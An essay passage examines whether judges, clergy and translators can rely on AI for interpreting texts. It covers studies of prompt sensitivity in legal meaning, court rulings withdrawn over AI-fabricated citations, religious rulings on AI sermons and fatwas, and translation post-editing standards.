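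Others want models to decide whole cases. The appellate lawyer Adam Unikowsky gave Claude the briefs from Supreme Court cases and judged its rulings to be correct or at least reasonable. Jack Kieffaber, a former clerk of Newsom's, helped build an AI arbitrator and argues that an ideal machine would be the best textualist. Grimmelmann and colleagues point out that the advocates of using models disagree about nearly everything else. Newsom asks about a phrase on its own, whereas Arbel and Hoffman supply every relevant document. That choice can change the answer, so a court would have to choose a version of the method before adopting it.

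### What is in the training data

Waldon and colleagues, a team from linguistics, computer science and law, describe four of the beliefs behind Newsom's argument from training data as myths, though they accept that the argument is attractive. The first is that the data reflect everyday language. A model first learns from a vast amount of internet text, some of it written by earlier models. Its developers then train it on sample instructions with suitable responses, and on people's or machines' ratings of its answers. This later training turns a text predictor into a chatbot that answers questions, but the material used for it doesn't come from ordinary conversation.

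That training also doesn't aim at correct statements about language, though the second supposed myth is that it does. Developers reward answers for being helpful and safe, among other things. In a public set of ratings from the chipmaker Nvidia, a model asked for rhymes with "flung" offered "ring", "wing", "king" and "stung". Raters gave the answer three out of four for helpfulness and two for correctness. The example shows that bad judgments about English get into the data, but not how much they affect the finished model. Waldon and colleagues acknowledge that they examined only a few entries from two public datasets.

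Their third objection would hold even if the data were perfect. Newsom assumed that a model can report the patterns it has learned, much as a lexicographer sums up a file of examples. Waldon and colleagues cite an experiment by Jennifer Hu and Roger Levy that casts doubt on this. Models generally gave "Every child has studied" a higher probability than "Every child have studied", but when asked directly whether a sentence was good English, their answers sometimes conflicted with those probabilities. A chatbot's definition may therefore echo what people on the internet say about a word instead of how they use it. Because of this mismatch, Newsom's method and Arbel and Hoffman's could also produce different answers from the same model.

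Models are no less open to bias than dictionaries, contrary to the remaining myth. A chatbot's answer depends partly on hidden instructions from its developer, earlier messages and deliberate randomness in its choice of words. The linguist Jesse Egbert and the former Utah judge Thomas Lee asked ChatGPT the trampoline question 100 times. It answered yes 68 times, said 18 times that the work could count, though not in the traditional sense, and said 14 times that the work could count under certain conditions. When they told it that its yes was wrong, it changed its answer. No judge would publish a conversation like that, so Waldon and colleagues looked for wordings that would seem innocent in a judicial opinion.

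### How far the answers move

They tested Ministral-8B, a small model that anyone can download, with settings that make the results repeatable. When they asked it Newsom's own questions, its answers largely matched those of the chatbots he had used. When they added "If not, what would you call it?", the model replied that installing a trampoline is not typically considered landscaping. For *Deleon*, they asked what kinds of meanings people associate with "physically restrained", and the model listed six, including feeling held back emotionally.

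The trampoline result is more convincing than the other, since a request for several kinds of meaning will naturally produce some figurative ones, and the model's first five still mostly involved physical control. But the added trampoline question also hints that the answer might be no, although Waldon and colleagues regard it as neutral. They report one output for each wording from one small model, and describe the exercise as a demonstration of a risk.

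Some of the same researchers then ran a much larger test, reported in *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025). They used 138 invented insurance disputes, each of which depended on the meaning of an ordinary word. One was about whether a navigation device in a car is an "accessory". About 30 people had already judged each dispute in an earlier survey. The researchers put every dispute to 15 models in nine wordings, including "is John covered by the insurance—yes or no?", the same question with "no or yes", and versions that asked the model to agree or disagree with a statement. The model reached the same conclusion under all nine wordings in only nine of the 2,070 pairs of a model and a dispute.

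That figure overstates how much the models' answers would vary if a judge used them. Some of the wordings are hard even for people, such as asking whether one disagrees that John is *not* covered. Four of the nine wordings produced 67 percent of the answers that differed from a model's majority answer. Without those four, the models were unanimous in 33 percent of cases. The plain yes-or-no question, which is closest to what a judge would type, produced an answer that differed from the majority in only 188 of the 2,070 pairs.

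The models also differed greatly. The table compares four of them on steadiness and on how well their probabilities tracked the share of people who thought the policyholder was covered. The second measure is R², which runs from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (a perfect one). Each model's R² is from the wording that gave it the best result.

| Model | Disputes with the same conclusion in at least eight of nine wordings | Best match with people's judgments (R²) |
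|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 68 of 138 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 2 of 138 | 0.52 |
| Ministral-8B | 19 of 138 | 0.27 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 34 of 138 | 0.20 |

GPT-4 was far steadier than Ministral-8B, the model in the trampoline demonstration, so that demonstration probably overstates how easily a larger chatbot would change its answer. But steadiness alone proves little, since the smaller Llama looks steadier than the larger one yet denied coverage in all 138 disputes when asked the plain question. GPT-4's best result was a moderate match with people's answers. With the most favourable cut-off, chosen after seeing the survey, its probabilities would predict the majority's view in 83 percent of disputes, compared with 61 percent for always guessing "covered".

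Purushothama and colleagues chose models with little or no training beyond the first stages, because Newsom's argument rests on the size of the training data. Their results count strongly against the idea that training on a great deal of English is enough. They are weaker evidence about commercial chatbots, which receive much more training after those stages. GPT-4 is a commercial model, but it dates from 2023, and current models are much more capable. The researchers have published their code, so anyone could test the models judges would use today on the same 138 disputes.

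*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) gives some reason to expect better results. It found that much of seven models' apparent sensitivity to wording came from rigid scoring, which can miss a correct answer phrased in an unexpected way. When a model graded the answers instead, the variation fell substantially. But the study's tasks were not legal, and Purushothama and colleagues had checked their own scoring by hand against the models' written answers. They also report that the law professor Jonathan Choi, using a different design, rephrased each of five questions from Arbel and Hoffman's work 2,000 times and found considerable sensitivity across several models and ways of scoring.

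### Would a steady answer be evidence of meaning?

A future model that gave the same answer however the question was phrased would close what Grimmelmann and colleagues call the reliability gap. They also describe an "epistemic" gap between what the method measures and what it is supposed to measure. They compare this to surveying people who buy breakfast cereal about the surface temperature of the sun. However large and careful the survey, it would measure only what shoppers believe. Likewise, the 94.72 percent in the prenuptial example measures how likely Davinci-003 was to produce a particular word next. Someone still has to show that this number tracks how English speakers would read the agreement.

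This gap affects a court's legitimacy as well as its accuracy. People accept a judge's ruling partly because the judge has reasoned from the legal sources to the conclusion, and the written opinion is supposed to record that reasoning. A model can produce an opinion without it, so a convincing opinion no longer shows that anyone has reasoned carefully. Grimmelmann and colleagues therefore reject Unikowsky's argument from persuasiveness. They don't rule out machine judging, but they want generative interpretation to gain acceptance as surveys did in trademark cases, through methods that other people can test.

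The cereal comparison is a little unfair, because how people understand a word is at least part of what it means, while shoppers' beliefs have no effect on the sun. If a model reliably predicted the answers of a representative sample of readers, a textualist would have good reason to consult it. The survey of insurance disputes is valuable because its results can be used to check the models' answers.

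Some critics would object even if a model's answers perfectly matched those of human readers. Catanzaro argues in *The Dead Law Theory* that reliability is irrelevant because a model handles symbols without access to what they mean. That objection applies less to a judge who uses a model only to predict what readers would say, since accurate prediction doesn't require understanding. In *Judges Shouldn't Rely on AI for the Ordinary Meaning of Text*, Curl, Henderson and colleagues (2025) object that private companies' interests shape the models, a political problem that better engineering would not remove. A company could be a party to a case that depends on a word its own model defines. Gur-Arieh and colleagues question the assumption that a contested term has one correct reading for the model to find.

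### Are the alternatives any better?

Defenders of the method can reply that judges have never had a neutral tool. Judges can pick the dictionary whose definition suits them, and the canons of interpretation often support opposite readings. A judge who relies on intuition alone may be confident in an unrepresentative reading. Psychologists have found that people overestimate how many others share their reading of a text, and Waldon and colleagues cite evidence that this happens in legal interpretation too.

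This reply answers critics who hold models to a standard that dictionaries would also fail, but it gives no reason to prefer models to dictionaries. Pruss and Allen argue that judges still make discretionary choices when they use models, and a judge can pick a prompt to suit a preferred result as easily as a dictionary. A dictionary stays the same after the judgment, but a company may change or withdraw its chatbot, which would prevent an appeals court from repeating the question. For this reason, Waldon and colleagues recommend downloadable models and a full record of prompts and settings, so that the losing side can examine the model under the same conditions.

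Asking a model the same question thirty times, as Newsom did, shows how much chance affects the answer, but a judge has to reword the question to find out whether the phrasing decided it. Newsom came to see the variation among the model's answers as reflecting the variety in ordinary people's speech. A critic writing for The Volokh Conspiracy disagrees and has the better argument, because developers can change how much a model's answers vary by adjusting a setting, which doesn't change how the public speaks. If rewording the question changes the answer, the legal text may be unclear or the model may be unreliable, and the judge can't tell which from the answers alone.

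Waldon and colleagues prefer to use models to find arguments. They asked Ministral-8B for the strongest case that physical restraint requires contact or a device and then, in a new chat, for the strongest case that it doesn't. The arguments for the first view included a sensible contrast between physical and psychological restraint. They also included a made-up Merriam-Webster definition and a claim that no other reading was widely accepted, even though federal appeals courts disagree about whether pointing a gun at someone is enough. Still, reading both sets of arguments gives a judge some protection against ambiguity collapse, and an unstable answer does less harm when the judge treats it as a suggestion to check. Some pastors want rival readings from their AI tools for much the same reason.

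### What the rules allow

The US federal judiciary issued interim guidance on AI on July 31, 2025. It permits judges and their staff to use and experiment with AI tools, but cautions against delegating core judicial functions such as deciding cases. Under the guidance, users should verify the tools' output, remain accountable for it, and consider whether to disclose their use of AI, though they don't have to disclose it. It also encourages individual courts to adopt their own policies. Newsom's experiments seem compatible with the guidance, since he published his questions and made the decision himself.

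By then two federal trial judges had withdrawn rulings. In New Jersey, Judge Julien Neals had refused to dismiss a securities lawsuit in an opinion that contained false quotations and misstated the outcomes of earlier cases. In Mississippi, Judge Henry Wingate had temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public education, in an order that named people who were not parties to the case and misquoted the law. Lawyers in the two cases noticed the errors, but neither judge publicly attributed them to AI until October 2025, after Senator Charles Grassley wrote to ask about them.

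Neals replied that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research without permission. Wingate said that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order. Both judges said that the drafts had gone out before the usual review. Neals then put his ban on generative AI in writing. Wingate began requiring a second clerk to check every draft and attach printed copies of the cases it cites. These are sensible precautions against fabrication, and the printed cases also make misreadings easier to find. But they apply only in the two judges' own chambers. Many courts now require lawyers to vouch for their citations when they file, and the interim guidance created no similar requirement for judges.

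The European Union's AI Act regulates the tools themselves. It classes AI systems as high-risk if they are intended to help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a particular case. Purely administrative uses, such as removing names from judgments, fall outside the category, and so may tools that do only preparatory work. Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep technical documentation and design the systems so that people can oversee them. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, stay alert to automation bias and disregard the system's output. A court that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. The Act's preamble adds that AI may support judges but that a human must make the final decision.

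These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, and in May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to postpone the date to December 2, 2027, subject to formal adoption. A system's classification depends largely on the purpose its developer intends for it. A research assistant sold to courts for interpreting statutes would normally be high-risk. An ordinary chatbot may not be, even when a judge uses it to ask what "landscaping" means.

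## What have religious communities decided about AI and scripture?

Most of the religious authorities that have spoken on the subject let clergy research a passage with AI, but most object to AI preaching or issuing rulings on it. They agree less about using AI to decide what the passage means. Few have made binding rules. Their positions come from a pope's remarks to priests, opinions on the websites of Islamic legal authorities, columns by rabbis, and voluntary guidelines.

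A minister preparing to preach on "This is my body" might ask a model which theologians have written about the verse, and can then look up every name. Asking which theologian was right leaves the interpretation to the model. If the model writes the whole sermon, the congregation will take its words as the minister's own. In Judaism and Islam, clergy also rule on questions of religious law, such as whether a divorce has taken effect, and people act on their answers. These uses are hard to separate in practice, because even a list of theologians leaves some out and so can influence the interpretation.

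### What pastors do, and what their churches tell them

The best figures come from Barna Group, an American company that surveys Christians. It surveyed 442 US Protestant pastors in December 2025. According to Barna's *New Research*, 36 percent of them used AI to research biblical or theological topics, 24 percent used it to write or edit sermons, and 13 percent didn't use it at all. Barna says in its summary that sermon writing with AI has nearly doubled since 2024, but the earlier figure, 12 percent, counted pastors who were comfortable with using AI this way, whether or not they had tried it. "Write or edit" also covers anything from drafting a full sermon to shortening a paragraph.

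Mbah reports in *Many churches lack AI policies despite widespread support among pastors, study finds* that 94 percent of pastors in the study thought churches should offer some guidance on AI. Forty-five percent favoured a written policy and 49 percent favoured informal guidelines. But only 4 percent said their own church had an official policy, while 17 percent had informal guidance and 79 percent had neither.

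Mbah also gives the share of pastors, and of practising Christians generally, who felt positive about AI doing particular jobs.

| Job | Pastors | Practising Christians |
|---|---|---|
| Developing church programmes | 64% | 73% |
| Interpreting scripture | 29% | 58% |
| Writing sermons | 27% | 58% |
| Spiritual counselling | 10% | 47% |

Pastors distinguish more sharply between these uses of AI than practising Christians do. Pastors' approval is 54 points lower for counselling than for programmes, compared with a 26-point gap among practising Christians.

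Pastors and practising Christians also want different things from AI when Christians disagree about a passage. In Barna's *How AI Is Shaping Bible Interpretation*, 60 percent of pastors wanted AI to present all the major interpretations and explain how they differ, without choosing one. Only 10 percent wanted it to name the best one. Among practising Christians, 26 percent chose each of these options. Five percent of pastors thought AI should refuse to answer questions about such passages.

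The pastors' preference would guard against ambiguity collapse. About a third of them also wanted AI to cite scholars who disagree. But when Chao told models to describe disagreements among believers, false claims about sources became the models' most common error, so a pastor who asks for rival readings still needs to check the sources.

Churchgoers may want answers from AI, just as they do from a pastor. Christianity Daily reports that 34 percent of practising Christians in the November survey agreed that spiritual advice from AI is as trustworthy as a pastor's. Pastors have both pastoral and professional reasons to dislike a machine that picks the best reading of scripture. In Barna's survey, 63 percent of pastors worried about AI replacing spiritual leaders.

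Gloo, Barna's partner in this research, sells technology to churches. Gloo's *Screens and Sanctuaries* presents both the research and the company's own church tools as ways to help leaders choose technology. A finding that most pastors already use AI and lack guidance suits Gloo's business, though it may still be true. Barna's stated margin of error for the pastors, 2.8 points, also looks too small. The usual formula gives a random sample of 442 people a margin of up to 4.7 points, and Barna used an online quota sample, which isn't random. The gap between 60 and 26 percent is wide enough that this doesn't matter, but the two-point difference between pastors' views on interpreting scripture and on writing sermons is too small to be meaningful. The survey of clergy covered only Protestants, so it can't show how Catholic priests have responded to the pope.

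### Pope Leo's case against AI homilies

A homily is the sermon that a priest or deacon gives at Mass. In *Meeting with the Clergy of the Diocese of Rome* on February 19, Pope Leo XIV (2026) urged priests to resist "the temptation to prepare homilies with artificial intelligence". He argued that the brain, like a muscle, loses its abilities without use. He also said that a true homily shares the faith, which AI will never be able to do, and that parishioners want to see their priest's own experience of knowing and loving Christ. Leo phrased this as an invitation and attached no penalty.

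Even if every homily a machine wrote were sound in doctrine and suited to the parish, the argument about muscles would still apply. It might apply with more force, because priests who never had to correct a draft would get even less practice. Studies of other professions can test this argument, since it is a claim about what happens to people. The argument about faith doesn't depend on the machine's errors. A skilled writer could describe a car crash exactly as a witness would, but the description wouldn't be testimony, because the writer didn't see the crash. Likewise, a flawless homily from a machine would express a faith that the machine doesn't have.

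Leo's argument about faith shows that a machine can't give a homily, but it rules out less than he wants, because a priest who preaches a machine's draft and believes every word does have faith to share. In *On Christian Doctrine*, finished in about 426, Augustine allowed preachers who speak well but can't compose to memorise other people's sermons, as long as they deceive nobody.

Leo's argument is against borrowed sermons in general, which AI makes much easier to get. He could fairly object that a borrowed text contains nothing of this priest's experience or this parish's life, but that applies equally to a sermon from a book, and a priest can add his own experience to either. A pastor writing in Christianity Today points out that ministers already use official sermon templates and recycle old sermons for weddings and funerals, with personal touches.

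The theologian Brad East, also in Christianity Today, raises an objection that extends to sermon research. East holds that God calls preachers to study scripture partly so that the study will change them. Nobody can do it for them, just as nobody can exercise for someone else. This would count against asking a model what a passage means and preaching the answer, but much less against asking it which commentaries to read and then reading them, since East accepts that preachers may learn from scholars.

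Others object on grounds that no experiment could test. Evangelicals Now's *Should AI be used in sermons?* (2026) quotes James Burnett, principal of Belfast School of Theology, who argues that a pastor who delivers an AI-generated sermon preaches without the Holy Spirit. The sermon may sound eloquent, he says, but "it will lack power". According to Christianity Today (2023), the New York rabbi Josh Franklin delivered a sermon written by ChatGPT and then asked the congregation to guess who wrote it. They named Jonathan Sacks, perhaps the best-known Jewish preacher of recent decades. This doesn't refute Burnett, who concedes that such sermons may be eloquent, but it suggests that a congregation can't enforce his standard just by listening.

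The Vatican's formal teaching is broader and less restrictive. *Antiqua et nova*, a note that two Vatican departments issued in January 2025 under Pope Francis, says that AI performs tasks without thinking and should complement human intelligence, not replace it. Leo signed *Magnifica humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal papal letter) on AI, on May 15, 2026, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). Vatican News' *Pope Leo’s ‘Magnifica humanitas’* quotes it as calling technology neither "inherently evil" nor neutral, because technology takes on the characteristics of the people who design, fund, regulate and use it. The warning to the priests of Rome therefore seems to be about one task, not AI in general.

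### The case for letting ministers use it

In *Is Using AI in Ministry Morally Defensible At All?*, the parish priest Levenstrong (2026) asks ministers who are reluctant to use AI only to tolerate colleagues who do. That requires showing only that some uses are faithful under some conditions. Levenstrong argues that ministers who drive, fly and own smartphones already accept technology that does harm, and asks them why language models are uniquely bad. Levenstrong would welcome minimum training standards, but thinks a ban should require proof that a tool would be unsafe even with good training. The argument covers only today's products, and Levenstrong sees good reasons to stop the race to build more powerful ones.

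Levenstrong takes seriously the complaint that training data is stolen. The essay compares training on lawfully acquired books to reading, and proposes payment as the remedy for any wrong. But it concedes that the money goes to big publishers, while a preacher who posted twenty years of sermons online gets nothing.

The comparison with cars is a good reply to people who object to the harm AI does in the world, but it doesn't answer Leo or East, who object to what AI does to preaching. Driving to church doesn't replace studying for the sermon. Levenstrong's rule of thumb is "high-tech backstage high-touch frontstage", but ministers write a sermon alone and deliver it in public, so it belongs in both places. The slogan by itself doesn't settle how much of the writing a machine may do.

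British churches have more specific advice. In July 2026 the AI Christian Partnership published guidelines developed with the Faraday Institute for Science and Religion and tested in churches from four denominations. Mbah's *New guidance published to help churches use AI wisely* reports that the guidelines advise churches to treat AI "as an intern, not an expert". A person should check its output, and churches should use it mainly to criticise or refine work, not to create it. Evangelical Focus' *Artificial Intelligence is not just another resource* adds that the guidelines recommend AI for early theological research and for summarising a book of the Bible, provided it doesn't replace reflection and prayer. The guidelines include a template statement for churches to adapt, and aim to prevent what Baptist Times' *UK churches offered new practical guidelines for wise use of AI* calls "silent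 adoption", in which AI becomes part of church life without anyone discussing it.

Even summarising a biblical book involves interpretation. Any summary of Paul's letter to the Romans reflects a judgement about the letter's main subject, and Christians disagree about what that is. A pastor can check the summary's quotations against a Bible in a few minutes, but will notice that it favours one reading only if they already know another.

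Carey Nieuwhof, an author who trains church leaders, offers a simpler rule in Mbah's report on the Barna survey: "write the first draft yourself". This rule keeps the sermon in the preacher's own words and fits the British advice to use AI as a critic. It protects the preacher's own interpretation only if the preacher has also studied the passage before asking a model about it.

### What Islamic authorities have ruled

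A fatwa is an answer to a question about Islamic law from a qualified scholar, called a mufti. In *Using AI applications to obtain fatwas*, Egypt's official fatwa authority, Dar al-Ifta, responds to a member of the public who often asked AI applications for rulings. It says Islamic law permits AI in principle but doesn't permit people to rely on it for a fatwa.

Much of the authority's reasoning concerns how well AI applications perform. It says they give answers that may be right, wrong or contrary to established rulings, and that they don't follow a sound method. It also says they can't keep up with changes in custom, which can change what the law requires. Its claim is that no *current* application matches a qualified person, so better models would weaken this part of its argument.

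Another part of the ruling would apply however good the models became, because it requires more than scholarly ability. A mufti must be a legally accountable Muslim who is honest, trustworthy and of good character. According to the ruling, people who lack these qualities cannot be relied on "even if they are mujtahids", scholars able to work out rulings for themselves.

Dar al-Ifta has also ruled on using AI to interpret the Qur'an. Middle East AI News' *Egypt’s Dar al-Ifta bans AI for Quran interpretation* calls the ruling a ban, but reports that it forbids relying "independently or entirely" on AI's interpretations. Dar al-Ifta directs Muslims to established commentaries and qualified interpreters. The ruling seems to allow scholars to consult a model alongside the commentaries.

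In *Resolving Family Issues*, Egypt's Grand Mufti, ‘Ayyad, recommends using AI to find texts, compare scholars' opinions, translate, and prepare a question for a scholar. But he insists that a machine's skill at producing answers gives it no authority to issue a fatwa. He worries most about families, because a spouse who reads in an AI model's answer that a divorce has taken effect may act on it at once, when the couple needed mediation before anyone applied a rule. He also warns that a model's answer may leave out differences between the schools of law or mix their opinions into a conclusion that no qualified scholar would accept.

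Jordan's fatwa department has taken a similar position. Al-Anbat News' *Jordanian Islamic Authority Warns Against AI-Driven Religious Edicts* reports that the department cautioned against using AI or social media as a primary source of rulings. Two signed articles on its website, expressing personal views, explain what a mufti may do instead. Farhan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, allows muftis to use AI to draft fatwas and to find similar cases and opinions from different schools, if they still work directly with the primary sources. Farhan permits more than Leo, who doesn't want priests to prepare homilies with AI at all. Farhan adds that a mufti sometimes has good reason to give no ruling, and doubts that any machine could judge when.

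al-Sharif (2026), in *Utilizing Artificial Intelligence in Issuing Fatwas*, turns this into professional guidelines. Muftis should review everything the AI produces and avoid using it on major new problems except to understand the facts. They should also make clear to the questioner that the fatwa comes from human reasoning and that AI was only a tool.

The International Islamic Fiqh Academy, the legal body of the Organization of Islamic Cooperation, has no comparable rule. Its *Resolution No. 258 (3/26) Artificial Intelligence* (2025) declares AI permissible by default, on conditions that include a lawful purpose and transparency, but doesn't mention fatwas. Some clerics are less cautious than Egypt's and Jordan's. *Chat GPMufti*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes leading Iranian clerics who openly support using AI to help issue fatwas. Because AI competes with the service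 that official fatwa bodies provide, there is reason to examine their arguments closely, as with Gloo's figures.

### Information and rulings in Jewish law

Rabbis make a similar distinction between finding out what Jewish religious law (halacha) says and ruling on how it applies (a *psak*). In *AI for Halacha*, Mann (2026), writing from the Eretz Hemdah institute in Jerusalem, observes that people have never needed a rabbi to remind them of settled law. They ask a knowledgeable friend, and Mann expects them to trust a future AI in the same way. A new question, or a dilemma with conflicting considerations, needs a *psak* from a human scholar. Mann presents this as the broad consensus among rabbis in his communities.

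Mann thinks current models are poor scholars, though he finds some of their answers brilliant. They can quote sources that don't exist, answer a similar question instead of the one someone asked, or rely on one correctly interpreted source even when most authorities disagree with it. These faults closely resemble fabrication, misreading and ambiguity collapse. Mann asked three models which blessings to say over seven foods. All three were right about the foods with a single correct answer, but they gave different answers for the foods on which authorities disagree. The test was very small, but its result matters because disputed questions are the ones for which people most need a rabbi. Mann concludes that scholars who check everything may use AI to find opinions, but that for anyone else, using it for religious information is usually "highly irresponsible".

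The other large Jewish movements have addressed related questions. In *Halakhic Responses to Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Machines*, Nevins (2019) considered how Jewish law should govern machines that make decisions. The Conservative movement's law committee approved the opinion by 18 votes to none. It concludes that a human must remain responsible, especially in matters of life and death, according to Nevins's summary in *Artificial Intelligence*.

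A Reform rabbi asked whether he could take credit for poems he had made with AI for services. In CCAR's *Artificial Intelligence and Authorship*, the movement's committee let him use the poems but told him not to hide the AI's part, because the congregation would otherwise assume he had written them himself. The committee also quoted a developer's view that AI can't be an author because it can't take responsibility.

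### Why a correct ruling may still need a person

In a story from the Talmud, the central collection of rabbinic law and debate, Rabbi Eliezer disagrees with the majority about whether an oven is ritually pure. Miracles support him, and finally a voice from heaven declares that the law agrees with him. Rabbi Joshua replies that the law "is not in heaven", and the majority's ruling stands. Mann cites the passage to show that the scholars' process outweighs even a divine omen. By that reasoning, a perfectly accurate machine would be unlikely to overrule the scholars.

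A verdict is binding because a court gave it. A law student's prediction has no legal force, even if it matches the verdict word for word. In *AI Paskening Halacha*, Raskin understands rabbinic rulings in a similar way. The Torah tells people to bring their questions to the judges living "in your days", which Raskin takes to mean a living person.

The Israeli rabbi Abraham, in *On Technological Phobias and AI Rulings*, thinks this comparison is out of date. In his view, the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Judaism, had formal authority, but today's rabbis have none, and people follow them because they are experts and probably right. If a machine became equally expert, people could rely on it for the same reason. Abraham suggests testing it with the exams that rabbis take for ordination. He is particularly scornful of the view, endorsed by Rabbi Yaakov Ariel, that it is better to have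 a Torah scroll checked by a person who made a mistake than by a computer that didn't.

The disagreement is over whether a modern rabbi is more like a judge or a doctor. If he is like a doctor, people would have little reason to prefer him to a machine that was never wrong. Tzohar's *Artificial Intelligence can Imitate Rabbinic Rulings*, from an Israeli rabbinical organisation's ethics centre, claims that the whole rabbinic world now sees rabbis as more like judges, which Abraham's column disproves. But the article also acknowledges that models draw on rulings rabbis have already given, as anthologies do, so it isn't obvious why their answers should count for nothing. It instead defends the rabbi on the grounds that people who bring him a question are looking for a connection with another person as well as an answer.

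Abraham also thinks preaching suits machines better than ruling does, while Leo thinks the opposite. Abraham says machines can already produce sermons, because a sermon is meant to stir feelings and make connections, and has no right or wrong answer. A ruling is harder because its arguments must be sound. Leo would reserve the homily for a believer because he thinks arguments and connections are not enough. They disagree about what preaching is, not about what AI can do, so better models are unlikely to settle the matter.

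Several other reasons for requiring a person are weaker than they seem. Raskin notes that rabbis often answer the same question differently depending on the questioner's situation, so a rabbi must know the questioner. This knowledge does help make the ruling right, but a machine could in principle learn enough about the questioner, and a rabbi answering a stranger by text message may not know enough.

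Raskin also says that God helps an upright rabbi to rule correctly. Jewish Vues' *Is an AI Posek Kosher?* asks why God wouldn't give that help through a machine if it is for the questioner's sake. About Islam's *Can AI Be Used for Islamic Fatwas and Fiqh?* (2025) appeals instead to *isnad*, the chain of reliable teachers through whom Islamic knowledge has passed. A model is trained on the books but has no teacher to vouch for it. That objection is harder to answer by improving the model, though it may not persuade people who care only whether an answer is correct.

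Accountability is a firmer reason, and it applies whether clergy are more like judges or doctors. Someone who acts on a ruling needs a person who will answer for it, as a mufti answers to God and a lawyer who signs a brief answers to the court. Al-Sharif holds that muftis bear the whole responsibility for a fatwa and may not pass on a ruling without understanding its context and effects, so a mufti cannot simply adopt a machine's ruling and accept the blame for any mistake. A mufti who could not have recognized an error in the machine's ruling has not met that standard, even if the ruling was correct.

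## What may translators hand to a machine, and why are sacred texts treated differently?

Translators of business and official documents may let a machine write the first draft of almost anything, as long as a qualified person corrects it against the original. Translators of scripture disagree about whether a machine may write first drafts at all. 84000, a nonprofit that is translating the Tibetan Buddhist canon into English, has people write the first drafts and uses AI to look for mistakes in them. SIL Global, a Christian organisation that supports Bible translation, often uses AI to write drafts that people then check.

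### Correcting a machine's draft

Post-editing, or correcting a machine's draft instead of translating from the source, was common well before ChatGPT. According to the American Translators Association's *ATA Statement on Artificial Intelligence*, translators have been adapting to neural machine translation since 2016. They have since begun using general-purpose language models as well. Hackenbuchner and colleagues cite industry surveys in which about half of translation providers were using them, in the European Association for Machine Translation's *Proceedings of the 26th Annual Conference* (2026).

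Because translators were scarce, some early researchers hoped that post-editors would need to know only the language of the translation, according to the *Introduction* to a journal issue on post-editing. But someone who reads only French can't tell that a machine has dropped a "not" when translating an English contract, because the French sentence may still read well. *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026), which compares translation systems and groups of post-editors, uses an error list that separates mistakes in content, such as omissions, additions and distortions, from mistakes in language, such as wrong prepositions and bad spelling. A reader can find most of the language mistakes from the translation alone, but has to check the source for mistakes in content.

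The main international standard, ISO 18587, requires post-editors to have formal training in translation, professional experience, or both. It is written for full post-editing, which aims for a result comparable to a human translation (ISO, 2017). An annex covers light post-editing, which aims only for a text that people can understand. According to *How to deal with errors in machine translation* (O'Brien, 2022), a post-edited text must be comprehensible, correspond to the source and meet the translation provider's specifications.

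ISO uses "verification" differently from the courts. In the standard, it means that a project manager confirms that the job meets its specifications, which may not involve reading the source. The standard's term for comparing the translation with the source is "revision".

The German standards institute DIN (2026) published a draft of a new edition on September 11, 2026, and took comments until November 11. The draft refers to "non-human translation output" instead of machine translation, and one of its annexes covers generative AI. Its table of contents also lists a suitability check before work starts and a revision step after post-editing, neither of which has its own heading in the 2017 edition. According to Crossley's *ISO 18587*, the suitability check should help project managers recognise texts that are unsuitable for post-editing.

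O'Brien doubts that anyone can neatly separate light from full post-editing, because the amount of editing depends on how good each sentence already is. A bigger problem for interpretive work is that industry guidelines from the Translation Automation User Society, which O'Brien reproduces, tell editors at both levels to keep as much of the machine's output as possible. This saves time, but it means the machine's reading stands unless the editor sees a reason to change it. If a draft renders "Are you coming?" with the familiar *tu*, the French is correct and the editor sees no error to fix. Only an editor who stops to ask who is speaking to whom will notice that *vous* was also possible. A competent editor who follows the guidelines can therefore miss ambiguity collapse.

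The machine's draft can also influence the style of the final translation. Several older studies found that post-edited texts stay closer to the source's wording than translations written from scratch. Antonio Toral, a machine translation researcher who won an award for work on such effects, wants the translator to work first and AI then to help them make better-informed decisions. Toral's keynote abstract in the *Proceedings of the 26th Annual Conference* describes this reversal of the usual order, which Toral thinks particularly suits creative texts and less widely used languages.

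### More review where mistakes cost more

Translators' associations accept machine translation but object to leaving out the translator. In a December 2023 statement, still on its website in August 2026, the American Translators Association considers automated translation helpful for some urgent, low-stakes tasks. It contrasts a diner using an app to understand a menu with a patient facing a critical medical decision. The association also wants disclaimers on AI translations and expert translators to help decide when to use AI.

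The International Federation of Translators (FIT) takes a similar position. In June 2025, it updated its 2019 position on machine translation because generative AI had changed the field (FIT, 2025). In a separate paper on interpreting, FIT firmly opposes replacing human interpreters with "unsupervised, unrevised machine interpreting and translation". That wording does not rule out post-editing, because a post-editor revises the machine's output. Australia's association, AUSIT (2025), based its own position on both papers.

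These statements don't bind the people who buy translations, and they come from bodies whose members lose work when clients don't use human translators. But organisations that depend on translations have adopted similar rules. The World Health Organization sets requirements for its staff in *Internal facing* (2026) and *External facing* (2026). Cochrane has guidance for everyone who translates its systematic reviews of medical research, including volunteers.

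| Text | What a person must do if AI translates it |
|---|---|
| WHO internal email or intranet page | Add a disclaimer if nobody has revised the translation |
| WHO publication or official communication | WHO's translation team reviews and approves it |
| Any Cochrane text | A translator who knows the subject as well as the languages corrects it |
| High-risk parts of a Cochrane text, such as conclusions | The same correction, plus targeted checks |
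| Cochrane text that needs nuanced clinical interpretation | Nothing, because translators should not use AI for it |

Live interpreting leaves no time to correct anything before the audience hears it. WHO therefore forbids staff to use AI interpreting tools in external meetings unless its language group has tested and approved them. It also calls for supervision during the meeting, but most of the checking has to happen beforehand, when testers can only see how the tool performs on other speeches.

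Cochrane also tells teams not to use AI when deadlines or resources don't allow proper post-editing, even though translators in a hurry have the most reason to want a machine draft. It treats language models as riskier than dedicated translation systems because they may summarise or rephrase, and so add claims that the source doesn't contain. Its post-editors have to look for fabrications as well as the omissions and mistranslations that older systems produced.

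### At 84000, people draft and AI may check

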